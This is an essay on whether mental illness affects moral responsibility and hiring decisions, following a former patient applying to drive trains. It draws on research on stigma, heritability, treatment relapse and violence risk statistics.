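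The same diagnosis can matter in one case and not in another. King and May describe a man with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder who assaults someone at a sports event after a disrespectful gesture. Trouble concentrating wouldn't explain the assault, since plenty of people without the disorder lose their temper in such situations. But the disorder can make people impulsive, and if impulsiveness played a crucial part, he might have some excuse.

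King and May reject the argument that Ana can't be responsible for anything her illness led her to do because she didn't choose to be ill. They reply that if we trace causes back far enough, nobody is responsible for the sources of their actions, so the argument would excuse everyone, including people who have never been ill. They accept that a patient might sometimes be responsible for an earlier decision, such as stopping a drug that she knew prevented violent hallucinations. But symptoms often begin without warning, and philosophers disagree about how far blame for such a decision extends to what happens later.

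Even knowing exactly how a symptom worked may not settle whether someone was responsible. King and May imagine a father who misses his daughter's piano recital because he feels compelled to keep washing his hands. He probably has an excuse if responsibility requires a free choice between real options, but he may not if it requires only that he controlled his actions intentionally. If it requires that his actions fit his values, the answer depends partly on whether he sees the washing as an alien urge or as part of the meticulously clean life he wants.

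American criminal courts generally look for a similar link between symptom and act. King and May compare two Texas cases. Andrea Yates, who had been treated for severe depression, drowned her five children, and a jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity. Another jury convicted Eddie Ray Routh of killing two men, although he had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder and schizophrenia. King and May think symptoms plausibly contributed to both crimes. Proving that the defendant had a disorder was not enough for the defence to win in either trial.

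Murphy and Washington largely agree with King and May, but they note that some people's psychosis may be so severe that we should exempt them from responsibility altogether. King and May also go too far when they write that a diagnosis "tells us nothing" about responsibility. In the example of Ana, who broke a shop window before going into hospital, learning that she was psychotic that week would give her friends good reason to find out more before blaming her, though it wouldn't settle whether she was to blame.

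### When the diagnosis describes bad behaviour

Some diagnoses are much closer to moral judgements, and these are the hardest kind of case for King and May. Doctors diagnose antisocial personality disorder partly from a pattern of behaviour such as deceit, aggression or disregard for other people's safety, so anyone who hears of the diagnosis learns something about how the person has acted, which is not true of depression.

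They could reply that the past conduct is what matters, and that the diagnosis mainly names it. It would be circular to excuse a man's lies by citing a disorder that his doctor diagnosed partly because he lied. It would also be unfair to assume from the diagnosis that he is lying now. People would still have to ask why he told a particular lie, as they would with anyone else.

The psychiatrist John Sadler calls disorders that involve wrongful or criminal conduct "vice-laden". In 2005 he thought psychiatrists should remove them from their diagnostic manual, because doctors shouldn't act as police. He explains why he changed his mind in an interview with Aftab, *Vice and Psychiatric Diagnosis*, which shares its title with Sadler's 2024 book. He learned from historical research that people had treated madness and sin together until about the sixteenth century. He now thinks that moral conduct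 is a mental function, like mood or memory, and can go wrong in the same way. He therefore thinks psychiatrists should try to separate disordered wrongdoing, such as theft by someone with kleptomania, from ordinary wrongdoing, such as a starving man's theft of a sandwich.

Sadler hopes this would lead to less punishment and more rehabilitation. But for vice-laden disorders, he also proposes replacing the idea of responsibility with the regulation of extreme behaviour. That is very close to the attitude Strawson described, in which we manage people instead of holding them to account. Sadler himself worries that the potential for psychiatric abuse is growing.

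On one popular theory, narcissists are self-centred because they are deeply insecure. Arpaly replies that people who relieve their own distress at others' expense count as selfish beyond a certain point. She would also blame some people with factitious disorder, who may pretend to have cancer to win sympathy, though she would blame them less if they were trying to escape intense self-hatred. She is willing to revise her view of narcissism if scientists find a different cause.

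Murphy and Washington describe the philosopher Hannah Pickard's work on how clinicians treat people with personality disorders, especially borderline personality disorder, which involves intense anger, impulsive behaviour and unstable relationships. Clinicians who blame these patients often make them worse, but patients who are treated as unable to control themselves have little reason to try to change. Pickard looks for an approach between blaming patients and merely managing them.

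Pickard's answer is responsibility without blame. The clinician tells a patient that he has harmed someone, expects him to make amends, and helps him find better ways to behave. She may judge that he deserves blame, but she holds back "affective blame", the anger and resentment that people feel entitled to when someone has wronged them. Remembering what the patient has been through can help her hold these feelings back.

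Daphne Brandenburg argues that the clinician is responding to abilities that the patient has only partly developed. The clinician holds him responsible in order to help him develop them, somewhat as parents do with children, but without treating him as a child. This is Brandenburg's reply to a sceptic who might say that the clinician is simply blaming the patient less because he has a partial excuse.

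This approach suits clinics better than private life. A clinician has training and can go home at the end of the day. A flatmate who has put up with months of bullying may reasonably be angry, whatever the bully's diagnosis. Managers are somewhere in between, though they seldom need to blame anyone in Pickard's emotional sense. If a driver shouts at a colleague, the manager can insist that he apologise, and discipline him if he does it again, without resenting him.

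### What Ana has done since

Ana's hospital stay shows how ill she was six years ago, but almost nothing about whether she is honest, careful or considerate. Her four years as a bus driver show far more, because she has had to turn up on time, deal with rude passengers, and decide whether to report her own mistakes. If she has no symptoms now, her old diagnosis is no reason to give her less credit for what she does well or less blame for what she does badly. Her manager should thank her for covering a colleague's shift and complain if she is late, as he would with any other driver.

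Eidelson discusses a close parallel in which an employer rejects a man for his criminal record despite obvious evidence that he has reformed. The employer demeans him by ignoring his efforts to become a different person. Ana has a stronger case, since her illness wasn't a crime and she may have had nothing to reform. Carl can make a similar argument if he has driven carefully for years since his last conviction.

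But a good record depends on opportunity. If every employer had rejected Ana because she had been in hospital, she would have no reference from a bus company, and the railway might also hold the gap in her work history against her. Someone who left hospital last month has had no time to build a record since. In both cases, a fair manager would look at what the applicant did before falling ill and would not count the lack of a recent record against them.

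Staying well is also partly luck. Suppose another applicant, Fay, had the same illness as Ana and has looked after herself just as carefully, but has relapsed twice. Each time she noticed the signs early, told her employer and stopped driving until her doctor said she could return. Her choices are at least as good as Ana's. If the manager thinks less of her as a person because she fell ill again, he is treating bad luck as a flaw in her character. He may still have a reason to prefer Ana for the job, but it would have to be the risk that Fay will relapse again while driving.

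## How far mental illness is under a person's control, and how people judge it

Fay relapsed twice although she looked after herself as carefully as Ana did. If only what people control may count against them, it matters how typical Fay is, both in whether most people who develop a mental illness could have avoided it and in how much they can do to stay well afterwards. Researchers can answer these questions fairly well for large groups, but much less well for one person.

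### What heritability says about control

Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression all run in families. To separate the effect of genes from that of a shared home, researchers compare identical twins, who have almost the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings. If identical twins resemble each other much more in their tendency to fall ill, genes probably explain the difference. The simplest formula for heritability doubles the gap:

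heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

With correlations of 0.75 and 0.40, for example, heritability would be 70 per cent. The formula assumes that identical twins don't grow up in more similar conditions than fraternal twins do.

Heritability estimates are highest for schizophrenia, at about 70 to over 80 per cent according to *Schizophrenia and dementia across the lifespan*, a 2026 review. Other recent reviews give 60 to 80 per cent for bipolar disorder (*Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*) and 40 to 50 per cent for depression (*Dissecting the shared genetic architecture of bipolar disorder, major depressive disorder*). The estimates are much lower when researchers count only common DNA variants. *Common and rare variant associations with latent traits underlying depression, bipolar disorder*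 reports about 29 per cent for schizophrenia, 27 for bipolar disorder and 8 for depression by that method.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. One team estimated the heritability of schizophrenia in Denmark at 79 per cent. That doesn't mean 79 per cent of one patient's schizophrenia came from her genes and the rest from her life. Only about a third of the Danish identical twins of people with schizophrenia had it too. So Ana could easily have a healthy identical twin even if her illness were highly heritable.

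Heritability is also a poor guide to how much control people have. Short-sightedness is highly heritable, but glasses correct it. Genes can even act through people's choices, by affecting how likely someone is to smoke or drink heavily. Low heritability doesn't show that people could have prevented what happened to them, either. For example, being hit by a drunk driver has little to do with the victim's genes, but the victim didn't choose it.

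The part that genes don't explain is just as hard to interpret. For twins on a psychiatric register, *Concordance of positive, negative and disorganised psychotic syndromes in five twin samples* puts the heritability of various psychotic syndromes at 61 to 90 per cent and attributes the rest to each twin's individual environment. This includes anything that makes twins from one home differ, such as a head injury, heavy cannabis use or chance. A person may have chosen some of these and not others, and the twin model can't separate the chosen causes from the unchosen ones.

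### Trauma and poverty

Much of what is known about the environment's role in mental illness concerns childhood experiences, some of which, such as being beaten by an adult, are outside the child's control. Varese and colleagues pooled studies of psychosis in 2012 and found that people who had experienced childhood adversity, such as abuse or bullying, had almost three times the odds of psychosis. Studies like these can't rule out other explanations, for instance that a child who is already becoming ill attracts more bullying.

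Poor people also have more mental illness than rich people, and each problem can contribute to the other. People known to be mentally ill lose social standing and become more likely to live in poverty, as the sociologist Bruce Link says in Science News' *Plight of the Untouchables*. In the 1990s, a new casino in North Carolina began paying every member of the Eastern Cherokee tribe a share of its profits, which changed families' incomes for reasons unrelated to their health. This helped Costello and colleagues, who were already following children in the area, test whether poverty itself does harm. Where the money lifted a family out of poverty, the children's behavioural problems fell to about the level seen in children who had never been poor, but their anxiety and depression barely changed.

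Adults sometimes contribute to their own mental illness, most obviously by using drugs or alcohol. Even then they can seldom foresee the result, because most people who smoke cannabis never become psychotic. I'm wary of saying that nobody controls the onset of their illness, but a railway that assumed Ana did would usually be wrong.

### How much people can do to stay well

The case for offset control, meaning control over recovery, is stronger because treatment works for many people. For most cases of depression, drugs and psychotherapy help about equally, according to *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*. But a patient may have to try several treatments. In STAR*D, a large American trial of the early 2000s, only about a third of patients recovered fully on the first antidepressant they took.

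On the control view, it would count against Ana if she had given up a drug that worked and soon ended up in hospital. Trials that randomly assign patients to continue or stop give some idea of how often stopping makes the difference:

| Patients | Relapsed within a year on the drug | Relapsed within a year off it |
|---|---|---|
| British patients on long-term antidepressants who felt well enough to stop (Lewis and colleagues, 2021) | 39% | 56% |
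| People with schizophrenia, in pooled trials (Leucht and colleagues, 2012) | 27% | 64% |

Of every 56 patients who stopped taking antidepressants and relapsed, about 39 would presumably have relapsed anyway. If the drug never causes a relapse, stopping caused the other 17 or so, or 30 per cent. For schizophrenia, the same calculation gives 37 out of 64, or 58 per cent. So a manager who learns that Ana stopped her tablets and then fell ill can't simply infer that she brought it on herself, particularly if the illness was depression. Stopping is more likely to have been the cause if she fell ill very soon afterwards.

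People often stop taking their medication, and many have sensible reasons. In CATIE, an American trial of antipsychotic drugs whose main results appeared in 2005, 74 per cent of patients with schizophrenia stopped taking their first assigned drug within eighteen months. For some the drug didn't work, and others couldn't tolerate the side effects, but the most common reason was the patient's own decision. Antipsychotics can cause large weight gain, drowsiness and restlessness, so a patient may reasonably think the treatment is worse than the illness. Many of the trial patients who stopped went on to try another drug.

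The illness itself can also keep a person from treatment. A man who is sure that his neighbours are poisoning him may not believe he is ill, and a woman in a manic episode may feel better than she has for years. The loss of offset control can therefore be a symptom of psychosis. A diabetic who skips insulin doesn't usually have this problem, because diabetes seldom affects the judgement he needs to manage it.

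Money, waiting lists and other people's attitudes also affect how much control a person has over mental illness. Krendl and Perry (2023) note in *Stigma toward substance dependence* that effective treatments for addiction exist but relatively few people seek them, especially in the first years. Stigma is one of the strongest predictors of reluctance to seek treatment. Employers who reject former patients can add to that reluctance and so leave people with less control over their illness.

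### Ten stigmas

None of this shows what people believe when they judge someone like Ana. In the classic study, published in 1988, the psychologists Bernard Weiner, Raymond Perry and Jamie Magnusson ran two experiments based on attribution theory. According to this theory, people look for the cause of a misfortune and ask whether the person affected could have controlled it. If they decide she could have, they hold her responsible, feel angry and are less willing to help; otherwise, they feel pity and want to help.

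*Responsibility Judgments About Stigmas* (Watson, 1997) lists the ten stigmas they studied. In the first experiment, participants rated responsibility for each stigma without being told its cause. They gave low ratings to Alzheimer's disease, blindness, cancer, heart disease, paraplegia and "Vietnam War syndrome", and high ratings to AIDS, drug addiction, obesity and committing child abuse.

The researchers contrasted physically based stigmas with "mental-behavioural" ones. Participants thought people had no control over the onset of physical stigmas and tended to see them as irreversible. They felt pity and no anger towards people with these stigmas. They thought people could control the onset of mental-behavioural stigmas and could usually reverse them. Towards people with these, they felt a good deal of anger and little pity, and they were less inclined to help. Their views on which kinds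 of intervention would work depended partly on whether they thought a condition could change.

In the second experiment, participants also learned what had caused each person's stigma, and whether the person could have controlled that cause. People who could not have controlled it got more pity, less anger and more offers of help. But the information didn't change reactions equally for every stigma.

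The list doesn't support the conclusion that people blame the mentally ill and pity the physically ill. Of the four stigmas with high responsibility ratings, only drug addiction is a mental disorder. AIDS and obesity are physical conditions, and child abuse is something a person does to somebody else. The other clear mental disorder on the list is Vietnam War syndrome, roughly what psychiatrists now call post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants didn't hold veterans very responsible for it. Psychiatric manuals also cover dementia, so Alzheimer's disease could count as a third mental disorder. The list didn't include depression or schizophrenia.

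Yeung and Feldman repeated the second experiment with 804 Americans recruited online. They registered their plan in advance, and Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Understanding the psychology of stigmas* (2022) records that reviewers approved it before any data existed. They reproduced the original results. The contrast between physical and mental-behavioural stigmas had effect sizes of at least 0.35 in partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with one factor after setting aside the other factors. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.14 is large. Telling participants that a cause was controllable also raised blame and anger and lowered sympathy and willingness to help, but some of those effects were as small as 0.03.

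The difference in size is a reason for caution. Child abusers and blind people differ in many ways besides control, so control may not explain the big contrast between them. The information about causes isolates control much better, and it had an effect, though sometimes a small one. Yeung and Feldman also asked participants to sort the ten stigmas themselves, and participants put only seven in the same category as the original researchers had.

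One reviewer for Peer Community in Registered Reports also questioned the original design, because participants who learned about causes read controllable causes for some conditions and uncontrollable causes for others, and because the causes concerned particular people rather than the condition as a whole. The reviewer also wondered whether cancer or heart disease really counts as a stigma.

Still, it is fairly well established that people react to the cause of an illness and not only to its name. Watson describes a study by Sandra Graham and colleagues in which participants judged people who had caught AIDS in five different ways. They held drug users most responsible and people infected by a blood transfusion least, and felt angriest at the drug users, although the virus was the same in every case. The control view would require the railway to look into Ana's past in much the same way.

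### Illnesses that people fear without blaming

If perceived control explained the whole of stigma, people with schizophrenia would get off lightly. Zell, Thorp and Thompson (2025), in *The Relative Understanding of Stigma About Health (RUSH) Study*, asked 1,096 American adults about 36 conditions and behaviours. For each one, participants rated from 0 to 4 how far the person can control it and how much stigma society attaches to it. Some of the averages were:

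| Condition | Perceived control | Perceived stigma |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.96 | 2.12 |
| Bipolar disorder | 1.06 | 2.03 |
| Depression | 1.22 | 1.98 |
| Diabetes | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 1.77 | 2.31 |
| Obesity | 2.10 | 2.49 |

Across all 36 items, the ones people saw as more controllable were generally more stigmatised (correlation 0.62). But the items included rape and child abuse, which presumably raised the correlation. People see schizophrenia and cancer as almost equally controllable, yet the two differ widely in stigma. They also think diabetes is easier to control than depression but stigmatise it less. Obesity was more stigmatised than every mental disorder, so the difference isn't simply between mental and physical conditions.

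The question about control was also vague. Participants may have rated diabetes as fairly controllable because patients can manage their blood sugar, and rated alcohol use disorder that way because they think drinkers could have avoided it. A survey that asked separately whether people can prevent a condition and whether they can manage or overcome it would be more useful. Participants estimated how much stigma exists in society, so their answers don't directly show how they themselves would treat anyone.

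Krendl and Freeman (2019) found that people who thought depression was controllable stigmatised it more, whether or not they were depressed themselves. Blame seems to matter less when nobody could suspect the person of having caused the trait. Bogart, Rosa and Slepian (2019) found that essentialism, the belief that members of a group share some deep, fixed nature, didn't affect stigma through blame for disabilities that people were born with. Dora's birthmark is presumably similar. People who avoid her probably don't think it's her fault, so telling them that it isn't would do her little good.

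### What happens when people hear that the cause is biological

Doctors and campaigners have often hoped that people would stop blaming patients for depression if it were explained by a faulty gene or a chemical imbalance rather than weakness. Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener (2013), in *The 'side effects' of medicalization*, pooled 28 experiments on the effects of biological explanations. These explanations did reduce blame, but they also made people more pessimistic about recovery and more likely to see patients as dangerous. The finding about danger may partly reflect journals' tendency to publish positive results. On average, biological explanations didn't change how much distance people wanted to keep from patients.

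Loughman and Haslam (2018), in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, looked only at explanations that involve the brain, and their seven experiments gave a gloomier picture. The figures are differences in standard deviations between people who heard a brain explanation and people who heard a psychological or social one:

| Reaction | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
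|---|---|---|
| Blame | −0.24 | −0.73 to 0.26 |
| Desire for social distance | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Perceived dangerousness | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Pessimism about recovery | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |

Loughman and Haslam conclude that brain explanations aren't linked to less blame. That seems too strong for the experiments, since only four measured blame and the interval includes a sizeable fall. Their correlational studies are better evidence, because they showed no fall. The harmful effects are small but in the same direction. None of the experiments shows whether a brain explanation is worse than no explanation.

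Haslam and Kvaale suggest that the same explanation lowers blame and raises fear because people take a biological cause as a sign of a hidden essence. Someone with a defective brain then seems to be a different kind of person, who will never recover. Loughman and Haslam mention a simpler possibility, that a man who couldn't help what he did last year may not be able to help what he does next year. The better Ana convinces the railway that her illness was entirely out of her control, the more reason she gives it to worry that the illness will come back without warning. How far the public's fear matches actual rates of violence is a separate matter.

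The pattern varies between disorders. *The Role of Genetic Explanations of Substance Use Disorders in Shaping Stigma*, a 2026 review, reports that genetic explanations of addiction consistently reduce blame but have less consistent effects on other kinds of stigma. That makes sense if blame is a larger part of the stigma that people with addictions face. *How Will the Mild Encephalitis Hypothesis of Schizophrenia Influence Stigmatization?* describes a survey of 1,241 people. Those who believed schizophrenia has genetic causes wanted milder punishment for patients' violent acts, but they also kept more distance from patients' siblings, who weren't ill.

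*Languaging psychopathology* reports that in several studies clinicians, too, felt less empathy for a patient after reading a neurobiological explanation. *Professional Perspectives on Mental Distress* adds that biological accounts can help to justify forced medication and involuntary hospital stays. People who no longer blame a patient may begin to treat him as someone to be managed, which is what Strawson called the objective attitude.

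### Campaigns that say "it's not their fault"

Surveys in Germany give some idea of how much thirty years of such messages can change attitudes. Researchers questioned people in the western states in 1990, 2001, 2011 and 2020, each time describing a person with schizophrenia or depression without naming the illness. *Dignity in mental health care* reports that the desire for distance from the person with schizophrenia rose in six of seven situations, including renting the person a room. For depression, it fell in two situations and rose in one.

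The public came to see both schizophrenia and depression as more biological, but attitudes to schizophrenia worsened while attitudes to depression improved. *Putting yourself in the shoes of others* points out that the spread of biological explanations can't explain the improvement. The paper suggests that depression became easier to relate to, partly because campaigns stressed that anyone could get it, a message few people have heard about schizophrenia.

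If this is right, campaigners should first find out what people hold against the group they want to help. "It's not their fault" may do some good for people with addictions, whom the public does blame. It doesn't address the public's main objection to people with schizophrenia, because most people already think they can't control their illness and fear them anyway. The public would need to hear how many patients recover or, better still, meet some. Zell and colleagues cite a review of 72 studies in which meeting people with a mental illness changed adults' attitudes more than education did, though both effects were modest.

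Another problem with the slogan is that it implies fault would be a good reason to treat someone badly, so it leaves out the patient who stopped taking his tablets or whose psychosis followed years of drug use. As Clarke warned about the law, protection then goes to people who can present themselves as innocent.

Ana might do better to talk about her four years on the buses. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (2024) provides a little indirect evidence for this. It reports six experiments on automatic associations, measured by how quickly people sort words and pictures. In one, participants read about a heavy man who either overate or was heavy for biological reasons. When they also read that he was highly motivated at work, their associations between weight and laziness shifted about equally in both cases. Such information worked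 less well with groups the researchers had invented, and findings about weight may not apply to mental illness. Still, a good work record may help an applicant even with people who think she caused her condition.

### What research could and couldn't decide

Better studies could settle some of these questions. Most trials of stopping treatment follow patients for a year or two, whereas Ana has been well for six, and they seldom show which patients would do well without a drug. Longer and larger trials could show this. Research on explanations needs a comparison group that hears no explanation, and it needs to measure behavior as well as questionnaire answers. Sending managers real applications would be more informative than asking students how close they would sit to someone.

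But suppose a perfect study showed that Ana had a 30 per cent chance of relapse on her drug and a 50 per cent chance off it, and that the drug left her too drowsy to read to her children in the evening. Two managers could agree on every number and still disagree about whether she should have kept taking it. One might say that she took a needless risk, and the other that he would have done the same. They disagree about how much a person may be expected to put up with for the sake of her health, which no trial measures.

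The control view and the relevance view disagree about whether it is fair for someone to lose a job over an illness that was their own fault. No finding about the causes of mental illness could show whether this is fair.

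## What mental health histories and risk scores predict

On the relevance view, the railway may count Ana's hospital stay against her only if it helps predict how safely she will drive. But a mental health history that doubles someone's risk can still be a poor reason to reject her, because the accidents and crimes that employers fear are rare.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people apply to drive trains and 1,000 of them have a psychiatric history. If the railway hired everyone, 2 per cent of the former patients would have a serious incident at some point, compared with 1 per cent of the others. There would be 20 incidents among the former patients and 90 among the other 9,000 drivers. Rejecting every former patient would prevent 20 of the 110 incidents and turn away 980 people who would never have had one. The average risk per driver would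 fall only from 1.1 to 1 per cent.

The benefit is smaller still if the railway needs 10,000 drivers. The 1,000 people it hires instead will have about 10 incidents, so the rule prevents about 10, not 20. The same number of people have jobs, but everyone who loses out belongs to a group that other employers already tend to turn away.

Ten serious train accidents could kill many people, so a railway might reasonably do a great deal to prevent them. But it should compare this rule with other ways of preventing ten accidents, such as better automatic brakes or a medical examination that identifies the few former patients at real risk.

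Even if the railway replaces a blanket rule with a score for each applicant, the score can still flag mostly people who won't have an incident. Suppose the score has 80 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of the people who will have an incident, and 80 per cent specificity, meaning that it clears 80 per cent of those who won't. Suppose the base rate, the share of all applicants who will have an incident, is 1 per cent. Of 10,000 applicants, 100 will have an incident, and the score flags 80 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 who won't. The score's positive predictive value, the share of flagged applicants who go on to have an incident, is therefore 80 out of 2,060, or about 4 per cent.

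The same result follows from a short formula:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The last part, 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, is the positive likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 4 to 99, which is again a probability of about 4 per cent. The ratio would have to be 99 for a flagged applicant to have a 50 per cent chance of an incident.

The score is still informative. Only 20 of the 7,940 people it clears have an incident, so a flagged applicant is about fifteen times as likely to have one as a cleared applicant. That could justify a closer look at flagged applicants, but the railway couldn't truthfully tell any of them that they will probably cause an accident.

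### Violence after a diagnosis

The best figures concern violence, because Sweden and a few other countries can link national records of psychiatric care to criminal convictions. *Violence and mental disorders* (2020), a review of this research, finds that for most diagnoses, fewer than 5 per cent of people commit a violent crime over five to ten years. The figure is 6 to 10 per cent for personality disorders and schizophrenia, and more than 10 per cent for drug and alcohol problems. After adjustment for family background and other influences, the odds are typically two to four times those of people without a disorder.

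Lifetime figures are higher. According to *Genetic and environmental determinants of violence risk in psychotic disorders*, 23 per cent of Swedish patients with schizophrenia have been convicted of violence, compared with 11 per cent of those with bipolar disorder and 3 per cent of people with neither. A newspaper could accurately report that people with schizophrenia are nearly eight times as likely to have such a conviction as people with neither disorder, or that more than three quarters of them have none. Oxford University's *Review highlights risk factors associated with violence in schizophrenia* describes similar results from 24 studies in 15 countries, in which fewer than 1 in 20 women and 1 in 4 men with schizophrenia had violent arrests or crimes over a 35-year period.

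Relative and absolute risk differ most for homicide. Fazel, Gulati and colleagues (2009) found in *Schizophrenia and Violence* that 0.3 per cent of people with schizophrenia had committed homicide, compared with 0.02 per cent of the general population. The odds are almost twenty times as high, yet 997 out of 1,000 people with schizophrenia had not killed anyone. In the six studies that allowed an estimate, violent crime would fall by 3 to 10 per cent if people with psychosis committed it at the same rate as everyone else.

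Some diagnoses predict violence partly because doctors consider past violence when making them. *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour* reports that 9.4 per cent of people with a personality disorder were violent, compared with 2 per cent of the general population. But seven of its sixteen studies concerned antisocial personality disorder, so the link it reports is to some extent between past violence and future violence.

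Psychiatric patients are also more likely than other people to be victims of violence. Sariaslan, Arseneault and colleagues (2020), in *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence*, followed 250,419 Swedes with a psychiatric diagnosis, including drug and alcohol disorders. Within ten years, about 6.5 per cent had been convicted of violence, and about 6.4 per cent had been killed or had needed specialist treatment after an attack. Among people without a diagnosis, the figures were 0.6 and 0.9 per cent. Courts and hospitals record different things, so these figures don't show whether patients commit violence more often than they suffer it.

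### How much the illness itself explains

A diagnosis and violence may occur together because something else contributes to both, such as a violent home or inherited impulsiveness. Researchers test this by comparing patients with their healthy siblings, who share about half their genes and usually the same childhood home. In *Violent crime, suicide, and premature mortality in patients with schizophrenia*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2014) found that, compared with the general population, the odds of a violent conviction were 7.4 times as high for patients and 1.8 times as high for their healthy siblings. Patients' odds were therefore about four times their siblings', which suggests that family background explains some of the difference but far from all of it.

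The remaining effect is smaller for depression. In *Depression and violence*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2015) studied 47,158 Swedish outpatients with depression. Their odds of a later violent conviction were three times those of similar people without depression, but only about twice those of their siblings. In a separate sample of twins, the more depressed of two identical twins was no more likely to offend than the other. That could be chance, because there were only 88 violent crimes in the whole sample.

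People with depression who had been in hospital had 5.7 times the general population's odds of violence. The researchers left inpatients out of their main analysis because someone may be in hospital because of violence. If Ana was admitted because she couldn't get out of bed, that figure comes from a group that includes people with a very different history from hers.

The risk of violence depends heavily on whether people abuse drugs or alcohol. In the 2009 review, people with psychosis who also abused drugs or alcohol had about nine times the general population's odds of violence, while those who didn't had about twice the odds. Men who abused drugs or alcohol but did not have psychosis had about the same risk as men with both. The American MacArthur study, which followed more than 1,000 people for a year after they left psychiatric hospitals, found that those who didn't abuse drugs or alcohol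 were no more violent than their neighbours. *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* points out that many of those neighbours lived in poor areas with a lot of crime, which may have hidden an effect of illness. Sariaslan and colleagues add that patients who refused to take part were more likely to have been violent.

The newest large study suggests that depression adds little to what an employer could learn in other ways. *Depression and Crime Across Different Neighborhoods in the Swedish General Population* (Tayebi, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) compared 95,245 young people with depression with 476,225 others of the same sex and similar age who lived in the same kind of neighbourhood. Of those with depression, 3.2 per cent were later convicted of a violent crime, compared with 1.1 per cent of the others. Their odds of such a conviction were 2.1 to 3.3 times as high,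 depending on the kind of neighbourhood. After adjustment for earlier convictions, drug and alcohol disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, the odds were 1.1 to 1.5 times as high, and in the poorest neighbourhoods the remaining difference could easily have been chance.

Whether to adjust for drinking and drug use is debatable. Fazel and colleagues didn't do so in the 2009 review, because illness can lead people to drink or take drugs, and adjusting then removes part of the illness's effect. (They did adjust in the 2014 study of schizophrenia, and it made little difference to their findings.) The objection is a good one if the aim is to find out whether illness causes violence. But the railway wants to know whether a diagnosis adds information to what it could learn from a criminal record and a drug test. The adjusted figures are a better guide to that, and for depression they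 suggest that a diagnosis adds little.

### The comparison with young men

Being male predicts violence too, as these Swedish figures show:

| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Without depression, convicted of violence within about three years | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| With depression, convicted of violence within about three years | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| General population, violent offenders per 10,000 people a year | 3.7 | 29.9 |
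| Healthy siblings of people with schizophrenia, per 10,000 a year | 7.2 | 46.1 |
| People with schizophrenia and related disorders, per 10,000 a year | 54.3 | 184.1 |

Among people without depression, men were about six times as likely as women to have a violent conviction. Men with depression were only three times as likely to have one as men without it. A woman with depression was less than half as likely to offend as a man without it, so a manager who rejects her for fear of violence and hires a man without depression instead raises the risk of violence, on average. Women with schizophrenia, however, offended almost twice as often as men in the general population.

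Age matters as well. *The 1 % of the population* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) examined convictions among 2.4 million Swedes. Half of the men convicted of a violent crime had their first such conviction by about age 21. Men made up 89 per cent of all violent offenders, and about 2.5 per cent of violent offenders had ever been diagnosed in hospital with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. An employer who wanted to keep out violent people would therefore exclude far more of them by banning men than by banning people with these diagnoses. If half the population studied was male, about 7 per cent of the men had a violent conviction, so the ban on men would also turn away about thirteen men without a violent conviction for every man with one.

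Almost nobody would accept such a ban. That makes trouble for anyone who thinks an average is enough to reject Ana:

1. The manager rejects Ana because people with her history are more often violent than other people.
2. Young men are also more often violent than other people, and the difference is at least as large as it is for many psychiatric diagnoses.
3. If a higher average is a good enough reason to reject someone in one case, it is good enough in the other.
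4. It would be wrong to reject an applicant for being a young man.
5. So a higher average is not a good enough reason to reject Ana.

The manager could accept the comparison and deny step 4. Some car insurers charge young men more, and Oklahoma used much the same reasoning to defend the drinking law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Craig v. Boren*. This position is consistent, but it would require him to worry about an applicant's sex before her depression, which managers who are nervous about psychiatric patients rarely do.

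He might instead dispute step 3 by arguing that a railway that rejected young men would soon run short of drivers, whereas it can easily do without former patients. That difference matters to the railway, but Ana still loses just as much as a rejected young man would. The argument also implies that an employer may treat a group worse because the group is small.

A better reply is that illness can lead to violence by giving a person what seems to him a reason for it, as when a man is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him. Being male doesn't give anyone such a reason. Munch and Knudsen require evidence that bears on a person's agency, so on their view an employer could take present delusions seriously. But Ana has had no symptoms for six years, so this explanation doesn't apply to her now.

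I think the manager's best reply is that he can follow up a psychiatric history. A doctor can ask whether the illness is active and whether treatment is working, but no examination will show which young men are about to become violent. So the manager may be justified in asking Ana questions that he doesn't ask a man of twenty, but this doesn't justify rejecting her without asking them.

Age is also a special case because everyone is young at some point. A rule that train drivers must be at least 21 excludes everyone for the same years of their lives, while a rule against people with a psychiatric history excludes some people for their whole careers and doesn't affect others. Someone can therefore accept a minimum age without accepting a ban on men or on former patients.

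Ana's defenders also face a consistency problem, because most of them would let an employer consider past violence. In the depression study, a previous violent conviction was the strongest predictor of violent crime that the researchers examined, but only 12.5 per cent of the men who had one committed another violent crime after their diagnosis. If a group average were never enough to judge someone by, it wouldn't be enough here either, so these defenders can't object to averages as such. They can say that the men chose to be violent, but that takes them back to the view that people should be judged by their choices.

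I think the comparison is a decisive argument against rejecting people for past depression, and against any rule that covers every psychiatric history. It is a much weaker argument against being cautious about someone who is currently psychotic, particularly if they also use drugs.

### Working after an episode

The railway is worried less about violence than about missed signals. A driver who has never hurt anyone may still miss one because she is exhausted or can't concentrate, and there is much less evidence about this risk than about violence.

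Depression affects work, sometimes even after symptoms improve. In *Job Performance Deficits Due to Depression*, Adler and colleagues (2006) followed 286 American employees with depression for eighteen months and compared them with healthy employees and with people who had rheumatoid arthritis. The employees with depression had more trouble managing their time, dealing with people and getting enough done. Their work improved as their symptoms did, but even those who had improved clinically did worse than the comparison groups. The employees with arthritis had more trouble with physical tasks, so a physical illness can also make someone worse at a job, and which illness matters depends on the work.

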